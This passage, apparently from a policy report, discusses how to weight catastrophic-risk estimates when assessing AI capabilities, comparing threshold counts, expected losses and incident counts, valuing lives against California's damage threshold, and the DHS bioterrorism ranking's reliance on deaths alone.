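All losses above a threshold also count equally, whatever their size. AI that adds one percentage point to the annual chance of a $2 billion incident gets the same weight as if the incident were a $2 trillion one. AI that makes an existing $2 billion threat a hundred times as costly, but no more likely, gets no weight. Weighting by expected loss reflects these differences, but the weights then depend heavily on estimates of the rarest and largest events.

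The weights can also be based on either the chance of at least one catastrophic incident or the expected number of incidents. Anterola and colleagues' illustrative baseline implies about seven successful tier 5 attacks a year without AI. At least one attack is almost certain in any year at that rate, so no AI capability could add much to the chance. The expected number could still rise from seven to 14, so it is the better basis for weights when catastrophes are not rare.

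Combining deaths with economic damage requires putting a dollar value on a life. At the $8.75 million per life that Righetti used for bioterrorism, 50 deaths are worth about $440 million, less than half of California's $1 billion threshold for damage. A tester who converted everything into dollars and applied only that threshold would miss an incident that killed 100 people and damaged nothing, although it is clearly catastrophic under the law.

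The DHS assessment's ranking counted only deaths, so an agent that destroys crops without killing anyone would have had a weight of zero, however much damage it could do. The National Research Council wanted death and illness to remain the main concern but asked DHS to add economic, agricultural and environmental losses. DHS welcomed this advice but said the omission was no reason to discard the assessment.
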